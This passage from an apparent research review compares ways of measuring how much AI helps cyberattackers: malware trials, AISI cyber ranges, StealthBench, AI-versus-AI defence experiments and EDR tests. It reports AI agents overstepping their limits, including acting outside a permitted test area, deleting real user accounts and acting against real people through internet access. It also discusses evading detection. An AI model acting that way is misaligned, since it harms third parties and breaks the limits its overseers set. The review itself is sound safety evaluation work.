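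A malware trial would need similar oversight and strict technical limits. Participants could write programs with the technical features of malware but a harmless goal, such as copying a marked test file. They could work on isolated computers and leave every file behind, and the researchers could publish overall results without the programs or methods. Researchers might also recruit only professionals who already write such software, which would reduce the risk of training new attackers but leave uplift for novices unmeasured.

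Supervision by participants would not be enough to keep an AI agent within its limits. In the penetration-testing trial, people using AI made 505 attempts to act outside the permitted area, while those without it made 8. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but the problem was widespread. Sometimes the AI went beyond its instructions, and once it treated a participant's choice from a list as permission. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend technical barriers that stop an agent from reaching forbidden targets.

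Isolation would also cut security products off from their makers' servers, as in the Oak Ridge tests. Connecting the products might give their makers copies of the participants' programs, which would change later results. Researchers could arrange with security companies to keep the trial's files separate until a set date. They would also need a legal substitute for the services criminals sell to disguise malware, since an ethics board is unlikely to let them pay criminals. Without that substitute, they would underestimate what people can achieve without AI.

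### What a malware trial would have to record

The basic outcome should be whether each participant produced a working program that current defences failed to stop. Suppose a trial assigns 100 novices to work with AI and 100 to work without it. Without AI, five write a working program, and two of those programs go undetected. With AI, 40 write one, and ten go undetected. Five times as many novices in the AI group have therefore produced something an attacker could use. But someone who looked only at the detection rate among working programs would see 60% without AI and 75% with it, and might conclude that AI makes malware easier to catch.

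The trial must count everyone who started. Comparing only the finished programs would leave out the 155 people who never produced one, and so lose the benefit of random assignment. With success rates this low, the trial would also need to be larger than RAND's, with about 135 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10%.

Researchers could also split the task in two. Some participants would write malware from scratch, while others would receive working malware and only have to get it past security software, as the agents did in BypassGym. The results would show whether AI helps more with writing malware or with hiding it. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend focusing on bottlenecks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks.

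The trial should record how long each person took to produce their first working program and their first undetected one, and how long those who failed kept trying. It should also record the cost of AI, other services and paid help. In the penetration-testing trial, AI fees came to about 5% of participants' pay, or roughly $7.50 each, which is unlikely to deter many criminals.

Finally, the trial should measure how long each program evades fully updated antivirus products. On a set day, researchers could give security companies a copy, as would happen if a victim reported an attack, and record how long each company takes to block it. They could then ask the participant for a replacement and record how long that takes.

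## Can simulated networks with defenders measure uplift better?

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences. Evaluators can give an AI agent a goal inside one and record how much of the attack it completes, in hours rather than the months a human trial takes. A range covers far more of an attack than a file scan does. But most ranges have had no defenders, and they usually measure what an AI can do alone rather than uplift.

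### How the UK institute scores an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results from several ranges. For the earlier ones, specialists built networks with a chain of deliberate weaknesses, so that each step made the next possible. The score is the number of steps the agent completes. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 computers. The agent starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

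Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. However, the later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

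Counting steps lets researchers compare models that never finish, but completing 16 of 32 steps isn't equivalent to half an attack, because the steps differ in difficulty and an intruder who stalls halfway may have stolen nothing of value. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that step counts don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long task on track.

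Running a range is cheap once it exists. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. At that limit, a run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, which matters if the attacker can start again after a failure.

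### What an unwatched network leaves out

These early ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

A small chance of discovery at each step can greatly reduce how often a long attack succeeds. Suppose an agent always completes all 32 steps of an attack when there are no defenders. If defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing and removing it at each step, it will finish only 19% of its attacks (0.95³²). With a 2% chance per step it will finish 52%, and with a 10% chance only 3%. In all three cases, the agent would get the same perfect score on a range without defenders.

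An agent also has no reason to be careful on a range where alerts have no consequences, so its behaviour there may not show how likely it is to be caught in practice or how discreet it could be if its user asked.

### A harder network, still without security staff

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much closer to a well-run network. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has endpoint protection software and no planted route for an attacker. The agent starts with network access but no password, and must gain administrator control of the research department's Windows systems.

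AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

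Zero Energy completely separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, although the two had scored almost equally on Irregular's short evasion exercises. It did not separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra by success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

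Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's many caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

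The most important caveat for measuring detection is that no person or AI investigated the protection software's alerts or responded to the intrusion. A security team might have stopped an attack that typically lasted 15 hours, but the fastest run was short enough to finish overnight, when many companies have nobody on duty. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the results show capability rather than uplift.

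AISI noted that better supporting software could improve the results further. A September 2026 test by the consulting firm Booz Allen suggests that the effect can be large. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the firm scored 18 models partly on how far they got into a defended network, and used the network's logs to confirm their progress. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. When Booz Allen connected Sonnet 5 to software that gave it hacking tools and kept it on task, it rivalled Mythos. Booz Allen sells a product for disrupting AI attacks, so it benefits from alarming results, but a ranking of models without such software is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with them.

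### Solving a task and solving it discreetly

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) scores discretion separately from success. Its 14 small simulated tasks are based on careless mistakes that Dawson and Wood, who are security researchers, had seen AI agents make during authorised tests of real companies. Each task has a careful and a careless solution. For example, an agent could prove it could change a service's user accounts by creating a harmless test account or by altering real ones. In one run, an agent deleted all five of the service's existing users.

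The researchers gave the tasks to eight models and collected 771 usable runs. Three language models then read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had been discreet. Agents solved the task in 68% of runs, but did so discreetly in only 44%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved the task discreetly in 54% of its runs.

These results show why discretion alone would be a misleading measure:

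| Model | Runs solved | Share of solutions judged discreet | Runs solved discreetly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 87% | 58% | 50% |
| Trinity Large | 41% | 85% | 35% |

Trinity Large was much more discreet when it succeeded, but GLM-5.2 had more discreet successes in total because it solved twice as many tasks. Similarly, an antivirus detection rate doesn't show how many working programs escaped detection unless researchers also report how many programs worked.

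StealthBench's definition of discretion includes not damaging the target as well as avoiding detection. That suits professional testers, who must not harm their clients, but a criminal might delete accounts on purpose. No security product monitored the tasks, so nobody knows which of the "careless" actions would have set off an alert. Dawson and Wood list a comparison with EDR products as future work.

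Using language models as judges adds more uncertainty. All three judges agreed on 88% of runs, but they were also among the eight models tested and may share blind spots. Dawson and Wood acknowledge that agreement shows consistency rather than accuracy, and no human experts checked the verdicts.

The model averages also depend on which tasks each model attempted most often. Opus 4.8 had ten usable runs on most of the tasks it did well on, but only five to nine on those where it never succeeded discreetly. If each task counts equally, its score falls from 54% to 45%. Another model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had five runs on every task, so its score stays at 40%, and the gap between the two shrinks from 14 points to 5.

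Nobody told the agents to be discreet, so the results show how they behave by default, not the best they could do if an attacker asked them to avoid notice. StealthBench also has no comparison group of people working without AI. Its main advantages are that it measures success and discretion together and that all the runs and verdicts cost only about $345.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reported 20 experiments in which an AI attacker faced an AI defender. The study was mainly meant to test whether AI agents could imitate known state hacking groups well enough to confuse investigators. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a small model made by the security company Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work. The defender had 30 minutes to secure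 the network before the attack began, then about five and a half hours to watch for the attacker and respond.

The researchers used two simulated networks, one modelled on a technology company and one built for military exercises. They counted all ten experiments on the company network as wins for the attacker, and all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates. They concluded that the network's layout determined the outcome, because the military network had much stronger barriers between its parts.

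The defender seems to have mattered too, since on the company network the attacker took over an average of 4.6 computers when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. The clean split between the networks also depends on how the researchers labelled two close cases. In one experiment on the company network, the attacker took over two firewalls and got no further, and the researchers counted this as a win for the attacker. In one on the military network, the attacker also took over two computers, after the defender's session had ended early, but they counted this as a defence.

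The 20 experiments had no undefended runs for comparison. In the team's earlier work on the same networks, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours in total for the military one, so the military network would probably have survived a session of under six hours even with nobody defending it. The earlier work is better evidence of what defenders contribute. It found that adding AI defenders reduced attackers' success by 0 to 55%, depending on the conditions.

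Detection also did not reliably indicate how well a network was protected. Defenders took between eight minutes and more than two hours to notice the attacker, and in three experiments they never did. On the company network, one attacker gained complete control in 84 minutes without the defender noticing. On the military network, another defender noticed nothing, but the attacker still made no progress. These two defenders would score equally badly on detection rate.

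Each combination of attacker, defender and network ran only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. The company network had preset passwords on some equipment, which made it easier to attack. A language model wrote the first account of each experiment from the logs, although a person then checked it. Above all, the attacker was always an AI, so the results don't show whether it did better than a person working with or without AI would have.

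### Adding a commercial security product

The defenders in those experiments used open-source security tools, while many companies rely on commercial EDR. BypassGym tested individual programs against commercial products. Prinos and Brush installed a commercial EDR product on a simulated network of eight computers and attacked the network 20 times with their employer's automated attack tool. They were testing two AI agents that chose the product's settings, so their June 2026 paper reveals little about AI attackers, but it does show how difficult it is to use EDR for measurement.

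On 18 May, the product blocked 111 actions during a test attack. Two days later, with the same settings, it blocked 991. Some of the increase may have come from leftover alerts, which the researchers didn't fully clear until later in the experiment. Either way, evaluators who tested one AI model on the first day and another two days later could easily have concluded that the second was far worse at avoiding detection. To prevent this, they would need to reset the product and alternate between the models in random order.

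Blocks were also hard to count accurately. The product undercounted some kinds of repeated block by recording them only once an hour, and one of its rules inflated the total by mostly blocking harmless system activity. In 2 of the 15 cases where the attack tool detected that something had stopped it, the product had no record of a matching block. Evaluators therefore need evidence from the attacker's side as well as the defender's.

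More than 98% of the recorded blocks came from the product's own automatic system, and fewer than 2% from rules the AI agents had chosen. Reporting that "the EDR blocked the attack" would have credited the agents with work they did not do. Comparisons of attackers have the same problem, because the vendor can change the automatic system at any time and outsiders cannot see how it makes decisions.

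Prinos and Brush used one product, one network and one attack tool, so other products may behave more consistently. Each experiment took up to four hours and required commercial licences, which many academic researchers cannot afford.

### Real systems and time horizons

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models on real phones, databases and other software with their normal protections, rather than on simulated targets. Each challenge gives the model a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, but nobody plants a flaw or suggests where to look. The model proves that it succeeded by finding a hidden piece of data.

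FrontierCyber mainly covers finding and exploiting flaws, the part of an attack that gets an intruder into a system or gives them more control over it. It does not currently test whether anyone would notice the attack, though Irregular says future challenges could require the model to reach its goal without triggering alerts. FrontierCyber also has no comparison with people working without AI.

GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many of the challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. The results by difficulty level are harder to interpret, because Irregular estimates difficulty before any model attempts a challenge, and its ratings did not predict what GPT-5.6 Sol would find difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively. Neither model solved any in the top category, and Irregular concluded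 that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

Time horizons express an AI's ability in hours of human work. AISI gives models a set of self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take an expert. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it estimated this length at 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every 8 months, or slightly less than threefold growth a year.

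Newer models are too capable for this measure. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could calculate a time horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit on its ranges. The limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

Of these tests of AI working alone, time horizons come closest to including a no-AI comparison, since AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the rest. But they compare an AI alone with an expert alone, not people with and without AI. A time horizon of several hours suggests that a model could save an expert that much time on similar tasks, but a novice might not have been able to do the work at all. The tasks also test isolated skills, with no defender trying to stop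 the attacker.

### Putting people into the range

Yu and colleagues randomly gave some human attackers access to AI in their penetration-testing trial. Researchers could measure uplift the same way in a simulated network, with defenders added. Ideally, they would run the same attack with and without defenders, because defenders may change how much AI helps.

Suppose 40% of people complete an attack on a network without defenders when they work without AI, and 80% do when they use it. On a defended network, AI might help people finish before anyone responds, raising success from 5% to 30%. Or it might make them so easy to notice that success stays at 5%. A test without defenders would show success doubling in both cases, even though AI increases success on the defended network sixfold in the first case and not at all in the second.

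Human defenders would make such a trial more realistic but less consistent. RAND's researchers called for tests with active defenders but warned that these are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders may also learn from each attack, so the order of attacks matters. AI defenders are cheaper and easier to reset, but the choice of model changes the result, as the difference between Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini suggests.

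Ranges also pose a safety risk. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing.

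The table compares the main kinds of evidence as measures of uplift.

| Evidence | What it measures | Comparison without AI? | Likely bias as a measure of uplift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rates | Whether security products flag a file or program | Rarely | Too low if attackers can disguise their malware or mainly save time; too high if undetected programs don't work | Minutes per file |
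| Human trials | How much people achieve with and without AI | Yes | Too low for newer models; short sessions and law-abiding volunteers could push it either way | Months of work, and pay for dozens or hundreds of people |
| Ranges without defenders | How much of an attack an AI completes alone | No, only estimates of experts' time | Too high for watched networks; may be too low for an AI with a person guiding it | About $1 to $85 per full-length run on The Last Ones, plus building the range |
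| Ranges with defenders | Whether an attack succeeds despite security software or an active opponent | Not so far | Either way, depending on the network and the defenders' skill | $168 to $429 for a typical run on Zero Energy, which took five months to build and had no security staff; more with human defenders |
| Time horizons | The length of isolated hacking tasks that an AI can do | Partly, through experts' times | Too low because of token limits and a lack of long tasks; too high because nobody is defending | Hours of expert time to set the baseline for each long task |
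| Misuse records | What banned users asked an AI to do | No | Misses users who avoid notice or use other models; Anthropic's risk score may be partly circular | Investigators' time, and access to records that only AI companies hold |
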